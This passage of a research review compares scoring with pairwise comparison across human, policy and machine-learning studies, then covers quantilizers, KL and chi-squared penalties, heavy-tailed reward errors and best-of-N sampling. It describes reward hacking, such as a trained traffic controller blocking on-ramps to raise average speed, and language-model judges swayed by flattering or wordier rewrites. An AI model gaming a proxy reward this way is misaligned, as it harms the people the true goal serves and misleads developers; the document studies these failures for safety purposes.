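He also recognises that someone could manipulate the agent by inventing extra options, and suggests ignoring outcomes with probability close to zero. That would block some invented options, but not one like the larger dagger, whose outcomes each have a one in three probability.

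## Are comparisons more accurate than separate estimates?

Whether an agent should predict differences directly depends on how much error its separate estimates share and whether comparing introduces new errors. Subtracting one estimate from the other already cancels the shared error, so if the estimates share most of their error, the agent has little to gain from comparing directly.

### People who score and people who compare

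*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants, assigned at random to score or to compare. Scorers gave a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities. The others saw the same items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the larger value. To make the results comparable, Shah and colleagues checked which of two consecutive items each scorer had rated higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

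| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
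| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their percentages show how often participants disagreed with one another.

Comparisons were more accurate than separate estimates in all seven tasks, by between 2 points (for taglines) and 29 points (for distances). People who scored each distance separately put pairs in the right order barely more often than chance. People may know which of two cities is farther away without having much idea of the mileage.

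The same person gave both scores in each pair, so a habit of scoring everything too high would already have cancelled out and can't explain the advantage of comparing. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and then subtracting. Working longer doesn't explain the advantage either, since the participants who compared finished sooner in every task. They probably saved part of that time by giving one answer per pair instead of two.

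A comparison also gives less information than a score, because it doesn't show how large the difference is. To see whether this matters when several people's answers are combined, Shah and colleagues repeatedly picked five scorers and five comparers at random and estimated the value of every item from each group's answers. They rescaled the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1, since comparisons alone can't determine the scale.

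| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Pairs in the right order, comparing | Pairs in the right order, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 64% | 56% |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 77% | 54% |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 76% | 65% |

The percentages are converted from the rank correlations that Shah and colleagues report. Scoring did better only on squared error in the spelling task, and the difference was tiny compared with the variation between draws. For someone who only has to choose the larger item, comparing was better in all three tasks.

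They also proved that comparing has a smaller worst-case error than scoring when its noise is low enough relative to scoring's. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) adds that this threshold doesn't depend on the number of items or answers, provided there are enough answers. But the bounds are too loose to locate the threshold. If comparing and scoring are equally noisy, the proof allows the error from comparing to be anywhere from 0.0002 to 80 times the error from scoring, and that is the narrowest range it gives. Shah and colleagues also offer more useful practical advice, which is to try both methods on a few items with known answers.

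Later evidence supports the idea that comparing is a separate mental process. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) analysed about 3,700 responses from six Mechanical Turk experiments and tested whether direct comparisons had the same distribution as comparisons derived from scores. The evidence of a difference was stronger for the more subjective tasks, such as judging taglines, search results and ages. However, the strength of the evidence also depends on the number of responses, which varied between tasks. The results don't show which method was more accurate.

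### What makes a comparison easy

People might compare well because they know some things much better than others. *Reference Points as Information* (Dean, Enke and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence from psychology that people are much better at judging which of two stimuli is brighter, longer or heavier than at judging the brightness, length or weight of one alone. It then models someone who is unsure what an option is worth but can tell whether it is better than something familiar.

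Suppose someone estimates that an option is worth the same as their current situation, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 10. If they can also tell that the option is better than their current situation, they can rule out the lower half of the possible values. With a normal distribution, their estimate rises by about 8 and its standard deviation falls to about 6. If their estimate had been 20 above their current situation, the same comparison would have raised it by only about 0.6, because they already expected the option to be better. A comparison is therefore most informative when the baseline is well known and close in value to the option.

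The same mechanism can exaggerate small differences. If two options have the same initial estimate as before, and one is slightly better than the current situation and the other slightly worse, the comparison ranks them correctly but puts their estimates 16 apart, far more than the true difference. This could mislead someone deciding whether an improvement is large enough to be worth making. Dean and colleagues present a theory and leave it to future experiments to measure how much of people's dependence on reference points comes from information and how much from preferences.

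Some comparisons are also much harder than others. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), Shubatt and Yang argue that a comparison is easier when the options are similar feature by feature, or when one is better in almost every respect. They measure ease of comparison by dividing the size of the overall difference in value between two options by the sum of the sizes of the differences in value on each feature. The ratio is 1 if one option is at least as good on every feature, and close to 0 if large advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel.

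They illustrate the idea with phone plans. For a customer who uses 10 gigabytes a month, the plans work out as follows:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte | Total cost | Saving over plan C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $11.00 | $3.45 | $45.50 | $9.95 | 0.99 |
| B | $32.00 | $1.60 | $48.00 | $7.45 | 0.15 |
| C | $10.95 | $4.45 | $55.45 | | |

Plan A costs 5 cents more in monthly fees and saves $10 on data, so it is obviously cheaper than C. Plan B saves almost as much overall, but to see that, the customer has to weigh $21.05 in extra fees against $28.50 saved on data.

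In experiments that fixed the value of each feature in advance, people chose the worse option more than four times as often in the comparisons with the lowest ratios as in those with the highest. Shubatt and Yang found similar patterns for lotteries and delayed payments, but had to infer the better option from a model of people's choices in each domain. Comparisons should therefore work best when the options are nearly alike, which is also when separate estimates have the most in common.

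Separate estimates aren't necessarily better for very different options. Shubatt and Yang point out that people often value an option by comparing it with a list of prices, and when that comparison is hard, their valuations are pulled towards the middle of the list. This helps explain why people choose a safer lottery over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier one, a well-known inconsistency. In Shubatt and Yang's experiments, it disappeared when people valued the lotteries in probabilities of winning instead of money. The reliability of a score therefore depends partly on what the scorer compares the option with.

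### Predicting outcomes or effects

Policy makers who can help only some people have a similar choice. They can predict who will do badly without help, or how much difference help would make to each person. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) compared the two approaches in a field experiment with more than 53,000 students at the City University of New York. The university and ideas42, a behavioural-science organisation, sent randomly chosen students texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who filed by a priority deadline from 37 to 43 per cent in 2017, and from 38 to 50 per cent in 2018.

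Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the university had sent reminders to only half of the 25,167 students in that year's experiment. Choosing those students at random would have achieved half the total gain. The common policy of helping those most at risk, here the students least likely to file without a reminder, would have done very badly. Starting with the students *most* likely to file would have worked well, but the university would have had to guess in advance that it would.

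They also estimated each student's response with a *causal forest*, which uses thousands of decision trees to find similar students, then subtracts the filing rate of those who got no reminder from the rate of those who did. Sending reminders to the half of students with the largest estimated effects would have achieved about 68 per cent of the total gain (95 per cent confidence interval: 60 to 77).

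The estimated effects were noisy. Suppose the forest has data on 100 similar students. Half of them received reminders, and about 40 per cent of each group filed. The difference between the two filing rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is larger than the average effect of the reminders. If none of the 100 had received a reminder, their filing rate would have a standard error of 5 points. No student can be observed both with and without a reminder in the same year, so the two groups contain different people and their sampling errors don't cancel.

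Athey and colleagues did best by combining the methods. They predicted how likely each student was to file without a reminder, then assumed that a reminder shifts the log-odds of filing, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], by the same amount for everyone. A shift that raises a 37 per cent chance to 43.4 per cent adds 6.6 percentage points for a student with a 50 per cent chance of filing, but only 2.7 for one with a 10 per cent chance and 2.2 for one with a 90 per cent chance. The preferred policy therefore favours students with intermediate chances of filing, and it achieves around 75 per cent of the gain. That figure is within the causal forest's confidence interval, so it is clearer that targeting by need fails than that the combined method is better.

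The experiment is strong evidence against choosing by predicted need, but not against estimating each option separately. Predicted need is only a student's chance of filing without a reminder. A fair test of separate estimates would also predict the chance of filing *with* a reminder and take the difference. The success of the combined method suggests that an accurate estimate of the baseline outcome can improve a noisy estimate of the difference. Athey and colleagues warn that this depends on the assumed relationship between the two, which may be wrong in other settings.

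### Training programs to rank actions

Researchers can more easily change only the form of the question when they study a learning program. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that use software tools to complete simulated tasks. At each decision, the agent could ask the user a question, search for information, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. The researchers copied the simulation at 1,036 decision points and tried every permitted type of action for one turn, then let the agent continue as usual. They scored each result by whether the task succeeded, minus penalties for interaction and for serious errors.

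They used these 3,115 results to train a separate program, the *controller*, to predict the value of each action. One version minimised only the squared error of its predictions. For *K* actions with prediction errors *e*₁, …, *e_K* and average error *ē*,

Σ *eᵢ*² = *Kē*² + Σ (*eᵢ* − *ē*)².

Only the second term affects the choice, but this version of the controller also works to reduce the first. The other version had an additional penalty. If action *a* had turned out better than *b* by *g*, the penalty was

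max{0, *g* − (*Q̂*(*a*) − *Q̂*(*b*))},

where *Q̂* is the predicted value. There is no penalty if the predicted lead is at least as large as the observed one.

With this ranking penalty, the controller chose actions worth 0.0309 more on average, on a scale where completing a task is worth 1. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on 330 random divisions of 82 task families, and the penalty helped in 250 of the divisions. The versions with and without the penalty had the same data, design and other training settings, so the gain comes from teaching the program to get differences right.

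Even so, the controller still scores each action separately, and Liu and colleagues have not tested a version that predicts differences directly. They also found that the ranking penalty can itself introduce an error. Suppose one action beats another by 0.9 in 11 per cent of cases and loses by 0.1 in the other 89 per cent, so that it is better by 0.01 on average. Because the action usually loses, the penalty is smallest when the controller predicts that it is worse by 0.1. Training on the squared error of the difference would instead move the prediction towards the correct average of 0.01.

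The controller also learned from only one result per action. When Liu and colleagues ran the simulations three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. On 89 new families of tasks, the controller did no better than always taking whichever type of action worked best overall. Learning differences therefore clearly helped within the original set of tasks, but there is no evidence that the benefit carries over to unfamiliar ones.

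Better choices at single decision points didn't always improve performance on complete tasks. When the controller stayed in charge throughout, it overrode the agent at 93 per cent of decisions and the overall score fell by 0.071. When it handed back control after proposing the same type of action three times in a row, it overrode 23 per cent of decisions and the score rose by 0.034. The training data measured the effect of one change followed by the agent's usual behaviour, so they were little help in predicting the effect of many changes in a row. The improvement is uncertain for new kinds of task, and serious errors became slightly more common.

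Separate predictions can also be good enough for choosing without being accurate in detail. Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Relational Learning as World Modeling*, trained a program to predict how actions change a database, such as how expediting one order affects stock and other orders. The program first sees examples of past actions and their results in the system it is predicting. To test whether it could guide choices, they had it predict the results of 64 possible three-action sequences, and score them, at each of 160 decision points in 40 simulated systems. They then ran every sequence in the simulator and compared the program's ranking with the ranking based on the simulated results.

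| Method | Examples seen | Rank correlation with actual results | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained program | 4 | 0.444 | 0.298 |
| Trained program | 16 | 0.590 | 0.208 |
| Trained program | 64 | 0.622 | 0.207 |
| Action costs only | none | 0.345 | 0.393 |
| True simulator | none needed | 0.732 | 0.107 |

Regret here is the gap between the best sequence and the chosen one, as a fraction of the gap between the best and the worst. It hardly changed between 16 and 64 examples, while the program's accuracy at predicting the effects of a single action rose from 0.524 to 0.687 in a separate test, where 1 is perfect. Much of the extra accuracy therefore seems to have come from predicting details that didn't affect which sequence ranked first.

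This fits the argument that an agent needs accurate differences more than accurate values. But the program made a separate prediction for each sequence, and those predictions ranked the sequences fairly well. Zhang and Kasneci didn't test direct comparisons, which might have ranked them better or worse.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, either by scoring each answer or by picking the better of two. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that pairwise judgements agree better with human ones but are more easily swayed by length and tone, while individual scores are more vulnerable to answers designed to fool the judge. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites several studies in which human assessors agreed more often when they compared documents than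 when they graded them.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether comparing answers makes a judge pay attention to the wrong things. They gave four open models, from two families and of very different sizes, pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. The models had to judge only how well each answer followed the formatting instructions, so the correct verdict was always a tie. When the models scored the answers separately, they gave equal scores in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. When they compared the answers, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent, although they were told they could.

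In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues used open-ended questions. They rewrote the answer that each judge had originally judged worse to make it sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges changed their preference in about 35 per cent of cases when comparing answers and 9 per cent when scoring them separately. This result is harder to interpret, because nobody checked which verdicts were correct. Scores could be more stable partly because they are less sensitive to all differences between answers, including real differences in quality. For example, a judge that gave every answer a 6 would never change its verdict, but its scores wouldn't help anyone choose between answers.

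The test with known ties is more convincing. The two answers are equally good and differ only in style, which is irrelevant. If the judge subtracted its separate scores for them, it would usually get zero. Asking it to choose must therefore have added an error. Tripathi and colleagues also asked with the answers in the opposite order, but that was not enough to remove the error.

Forced choices can also be unstable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared repeated pairwise verdicts with scores from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small OpenAI models. The average difference between the two answers' scores was 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other, and neither model scored one set of answers significantly higher overall. Yet when asked to compare answers, both models picked winners, and they often picked a different one when asked again. This does little harm to someone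 who only needs one of two almost equally good answers, but it matters more if a developer treats the winner as evidence that one model is better than another, or trains a new model to imitate the winning answers.

The ranking may also depend on the model chosen as a baseline. Tripathi and colleagues note that pairwise judgements can go in a circle and that rankings can depend on which options are included. Suppose a judge prefers model A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60 per cent of the time. Against B, A wins 60 per cent of the time and C wins 40, so A ranks higher. But when the judge compares A and C directly, it usually prefers C. Separate scores avoid this problem. Experiments that repeat the same evaluation with different baseline models could measure how often the choice of baseline changes real rankings.

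Most of these judges are small or were already outdated by late 2026. Newer models may be better at ignoring style or recognising ties, so the exact error rates are unlikely to apply to them. A developer can easily check any judge by giving it pairs known to be equally good.

### Changing only the form of the question

Comparing was more accurate in the human experiments, but scoring was more accurate in the clearest experiments with language-model judges. These results are compatible. People often lack a reliable scale for distances or pitches, but can still tell which of two distances is longer or which of two pitches is higher. Language models in the formatting test could recognise that both answers met the standard, but style distracted them when they had to choose. Comparing should work best when the options are similar in ways that are hard to value and differ mainly in ways that matter.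 Scoring works better when there is a clear standard and the most noticeable differences are irrelevant.

None of these studies holds everything except the form of the question constant. An experiment that did so would give the same predictor the same pairs of options, with known values and equal time or computing power, and assign each pair at random to one of these questions:

| Question | What it would measure |
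|---|---|
| How good is each option, asked in separate sessions? | The error in independent estimates |
| How good is each option, asked together? | The benefit of using the same assumptions for both |
| How much better is one than the other? | The benefit or harm of predicting the difference directly |
| Which is better, or are they equal? | The effect of asking only for the order |

The separate estimates would show how strongly their errors are correlated, and so how accurate their difference should be. If asking directly which option is better gave more accurate answers than that, the predictor would be using information that the scores leave out. If it gave less accurate answers, comparing would be adding errors. The test should include pairs that are close, pairs where one option is much better, ties, options with large trade-offs, and options that differ in irrelevant style. It should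 mainly measure how much value the predictor loses by choosing wrongly. Even detecting a fall in wrong choices from 25 to 20 per cent would take about 1,100 independent choices for each way of asking, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power.

For learning programs, the equivalent test would train one version to predict the value of each option and another to predict its difference from a baseline, using the same data and amount of training. Each option would need many simulated results, because a single result was very unreliable in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and the final test should use new kinds of tasks. Researchers could run a similar test on the existing data from the student reminders. They could use two separate models to predict filing rates with and without a reminder, subtract one prediction from the other, and see whether the resulting policy does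 better than the causal forest.

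## How far from the baseline can predictions be trusted?

Developers usually test a predictor on the situations and actions that the baseline policy produces, because that is where they have data. An agent that maximises predicted value then looks for the options with the highest predictions, which may be nothing like the ones in the test. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is to shorten everyone's commute, but the program controlling the cars is trained to maximise average speed as a *proxy*, or stand-in, for that goal. When the cars drive much as people do, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But the trained program made its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

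One response is to keep the agent close to its baseline. A defender of expected utility can reply that the agent should instead treat predictions about unfamiliar options as noisier and shrink them more. That works if the agent knows how quickly its accuracy falls, but it usually has little data to estimate this.

### Selection and loss of accuracy

The optimizer's curse occurs even if the predictor is equally accurate about every option. When errors are normally distributed with equal variance, the curse inflates the estimate for the chosen option, but searching more options still leads to better choices on average. Searching more options can lead to worse choices if the predictor is much less accurate for some rare options.

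Suppose the agent draws its options at random from what the baseline would do. The prediction is exactly right for 99 per cent of them, and their values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1 per cent are traps, worth −10 but predicted to be worth 5. The table compares this predictor with one that has no traps but whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 for every option.

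| Options searched | True value of the winner, equal errors | True value of the winner, rare traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 1.77 | −5.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −10 |

A test on 50 random options from the baseline would miss the traps 61 per cent of the time. An agent that searches 1,000 options is almost certain to choose a trap.

### Quantilizers

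Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise between copying the baseline and maximising expected utility. A *quantilizer* ranks the baseline's possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q* (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It copies the baseline when *q* is 1, and as *q* approaches 0 it comes closer to always taking the best-looking action the baseline might take.

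Let γ(*a*) be the probability that the baseline takes action *a*. The quantilizer drops the actions outside the top fraction and divides the probabilities of the rest by *q*, so its own probability *Q*(*a*) is never more than γ(*a*)/*q*. Let *c*(*a*) be the action's hidden cost, meaning any harm that the agent's utilities leave out. If *c*(*a*) is never negative, then

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*) *c*(*a*).

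The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times the baseline's. With *q* = 0.1 and a baseline cost of 0.01, it is at most 0.1. This bound holds even if the agent doesn't know which actions carry the cost.

No rule with the same guarantee gets more expected utility than a quantilizer. If a rule took some action more often than γ(*a*)/*q*, all the hidden harm might lie in that action, and the rule would exceed the limit on expected harm. Within this cap, an agent gains most by taking the actions with the highest expected utility as often as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

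In the example with traps, the hidden cost of a trap is 15, the gap between its predicted and true values:

| *q* | Chance of a trap | Average hidden cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 4% | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 3 | −0.28 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 15 | −10 |

The cost is always exactly 1/*q* times the baseline's because the traps have the highest predictions, which is the worst case for a quantilizer.

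*When to use quantilization* points out that the best *q* depends on how much predicted values vary and how much hidden cost the baseline has. If the baseline's predicted values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the guaranteed value is highest at a *q* of about 0.026 when the hidden cost is 0.01, and about 0.18 when it is 0.1. If all the actions have nearly the same predicted value, the agent should copy the baseline, because it has little to gain by departing from it.

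### What the quantilizer's bound leaves out

The bound applies only to harm that depends on a single choice by one agent. Suppose 1,000 trading programs each have a 1 per cent chance of making a certain trade, and the market crashes if at least 50 of them make it. On average 10 do, and a crash is practically impossible. If each program becomes a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, its chance of making the trade can rise to 10 per cent. About 100 programs would then make the trade, and a crash would be practically certain.

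The same thing can happen when one agent makes many choices. If *q* = 1/8 for each of two decisions, a harmful pair of actions can become 64 times as likely. The agent can restore the limit of 8 by ranking whole pairs and picking from the top eighth, but then it selects less strongly at each step. Over a long series of decisions, either the limit becomes useless or the agent nearly copies its baseline. MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

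Another limitation concerns hidden benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits an action's true value into the reward the designer wrote down and an unknown remainder. The only assumption about the baseline is that its remainder averages at least −*k*. The best guarantee depends on how large the remainder can be:

- If it has an upper limit but no lower one, a quantilizer has the best guarantee.
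- If it has a lower limit but no upper one, either maximising the written reward or copying the baseline has a better guarantee than any quantilizer between them.
- If it has no limit in either direction, only copying the baseline has any guarantee.

Hidden benefits matter because the quantilizer may drop the actions that provide them. For example, a baseline might include a routine inspection that scores badly but prevents disasters. The inspection's benefit could make the baseline's average remainder look fine even though its high-scoring actions do great harm.

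Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. In all three, a program that maximised the proxy scored highly on it but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also substantially outperformed copying the demonstrations in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying in the other two. This may be because a quantilizer has to learn from fewer examples. The top 1 per cent of Carey's 380 recorded pinball games, for instance, was about four games.

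### Penalties for distance

Instead of limiting the probability of each action, an agent can subtract a penalty for the distance between its policy π and a *reference policy* π₀, usually the baseline. The most common measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(*a*) ln[π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)],

which is zero when the policies are the same. With a penalty of β times this divergence, the highest-scoring policy has the same form as in Oren and colleagues' method, but without the shrinkage. If *U*(*a*) is the predicted value, each action's probability is proportional to

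π₀(*a*) exp[*U*(*a*)/β].

Developers use this penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. They first train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to give answers the reward model scores highly. The penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier version, which produced the kind of answers the reward model was trained on.

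The penalty depends on how common an action is under the reference policy π₀, so it can't correct mistakes about equally common actions. *GARDO* (2025) derives this from the formula, in which only the predicted values determine the agent's preference between two actions with the same π₀. If the predictor overrates the worse action, so that its predicted value is 1 higher than the better action's, and β is 0.5, the agent takes the worse action e² (about 7.4) times as often.

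### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can also fail to prevent extreme mistakes. The result applies when predicted values are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of a value above *x* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−*tx*) with *t* > 0. For any such distribution with a finite mean, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average predicted value and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the baseline.

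Suppose the chance of a prediction above *x* under the reference policy is 1/*x*³, for *x* of at least 1. A new policy makes predictions above some threshold more common and leaves everything else in proportion:

| Threshold | New chance of exceeding it | Rise in average prediction | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

The agent gets the same rise in predicted value with almost no penalty by going further into the tail. If the extreme predictions come from errors, the true value hardly changes. If the predictions were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a rise of 15 would require a divergence of at least 112.5.

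This failure can occur even if the predictor is just as accurate away from the baseline. Kwa and colleagues show that it can occur even when the error is independent of the true value. Suppose an agent accepts only options whose predictions exceed some threshold, and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted options eventually returns to the average across all options, because almost every option that passes has a very large error.

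Light-tailed errors are safer. If the errors and true values are both light-tailed and independent, and true values have no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit. Independence matters, as another of their examples shows. True values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for options worth between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. At every true value, the error averages zero. But a very high prediction is far more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large error than from an excellent one, so the true value of the options that pass a high threshold approaches 1 and goes no further. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre options, those worth nearly 1 are the likeliest to pass.)

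Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a language model were approximately normally distributed. A search for extreme scores found one text that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Producing that text 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35. With normally distributed scores, the same divergence would allow a rise of about 5 standard deviations. These reward models seem safe from the extreme failure, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed score only suggests that the error is light-tailed. Strong optimisation can still lead to worse answers when the reward model has light tails. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on the true value.

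Limiting the score to a fixed range rules out infinite predictions but can cause other mistakes. If a trading program's reward has a floor, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward, which leaves the program no incentive to avoid the worse one.

### A stronger measure of distance

The *chi-squared divergence* penalises rare actions more heavily. It is

χ² = Σ π(*a*)²/π₀(*a*) − 1.

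In the heavy-tailed example, it is about 100,000 for the first policy and 100 million for the second, so moving further into the tail now makes the penalty larger.

It also has a direct connection to prediction error. Let ε² be the average squared error under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under the new policy is at most

ε√(1 + χ²).

For a quantilizer, 1 + χ² equals 1/*q*, so if ε is 0.05 and *q* is 0.1, the average error is at most 0.16. The developer can measure ε on the baseline's data, though rare large errors make it hard to measure well. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives related guarantees for the Rényi divergences, a family of measures in which order 2 corresponds to chi-squared. Bounding a Rényi divergence of order above 1 rules out unlimited inflation for some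 heavy-tailed rewards, but the theorem doesn't cover tails as heavy as 1/*x*³.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence to ask how good a proxy has to be. They call a proxy *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is *r* > 0 over the situations and actions that the baseline produces. *Reward hacking*, on their definition, occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the baseline's. Measuring each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the baseline, they prove that

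true gain ≥ (1/*r*) [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)],

provided that the new policy does nothing the baseline never does. The chi-squared divergence here compares how often the two policies visit each situation and take each action in it.

For a single decision with normally distributed proxy values, the theorem shows how high the correlation must be before a quantilizer is guaranteed to improve on its baseline:

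| *q* | Proxy gain | χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 3 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 9 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 99 | 0.96 |

The theorem allows for the worst possible arrangement of errors, so a proxy with a lower correlation may still help. In the example with traps, the correlation is 0.32.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five simulated tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method:

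| Task | Baseline | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
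| Language model | 16.4 | 9.16 | 16.8 | 16.9 | not done |

Without a penalty, every program did worse than its baseline. The KL penalty compared only the actions in each situation, which was not enough for insulin dosing. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The chi-squared penalty prevented this by also comparing how often each situation occurs. For the language model, which effectively makes a single decision, the two penalties gave nearly the same result. The comparison makes all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because choosing the best strength requires the true reward, which a developer normally can't observe.

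### Picking the best of N samples

A developer can also choose among a language model's answers without further training. In *best-of-N* sampling, the model generates *N* answers to the same question and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. An answer can be chosen only if it is among those *N*, so it is at most *N* times as likely to be chosen as it is to be generated in a single try. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most *N* times that of a single answer from the model, the same limit as for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*N*.

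The possible gain from choosing the best of *N* answers grows much more slowly than *N*. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that when true rewards are normally distributed, the best answer is on average at most √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the mean. Even if the developer can always identify the best answer, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raises its average reward only from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above the mean.

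Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how this gain compares with the risk of error. Let *R* be the largest possible reward, and let ε² again be the average squared error on the model's ordinary answers. Let *C* measure how rare the answers of some better policy π* are under the model, as the average of π*(*a*)/π₀(*a*) when π* chooses the answers. If *N* is large enough compared with *C*, best-of-*N* falls short of π* by at most a constant times

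*RC* ln(*R*/ε)/*N* + ε√*N*.

The first term falls as the sample becomes more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows as the sample includes more unusual answers whose scores may be wrong. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the actual shortfall grows with √*N*.

With the best choice of *N*, the limit is roughly (*RC*ε²)^(1/3). No method that only samples and scores answers can guarantee better than about √(*C*ε²). If *R* and *C* are 1 and ε is 0.001, the two values are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. Huang and colleagues' method reaches the lower value by simulating a chi-squared penalty, under which an answer's probability rises linearly with its score above a threshold, rather than exponentially as under a KL penalty. More samples never push the method below its guaranteed level, but the best penalty strength depends on *C* and ε, which the developer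 may not know.

They tested both methods on school mathematics problems with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and up to 8,192 samples for each question. These are the changes in accuracy, in per cent:

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| Armo | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

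The cautious method clearly helped with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the better ones. Across all the tests, it tended to have the higher average, but many of the differences were not statistically significant, even at its best penalty strength. Both systems are small by 2026 standards, so the pattern is more informative than the figures.

How well best-of-*N* compares with other methods also depends on the developer's goal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-*N* is optimal up to a logarithmic factor if the goal is a high win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answer beats another policy's. A win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one equally as losses, so a developer who cares how much worse an answer is needs the results for expected reward.

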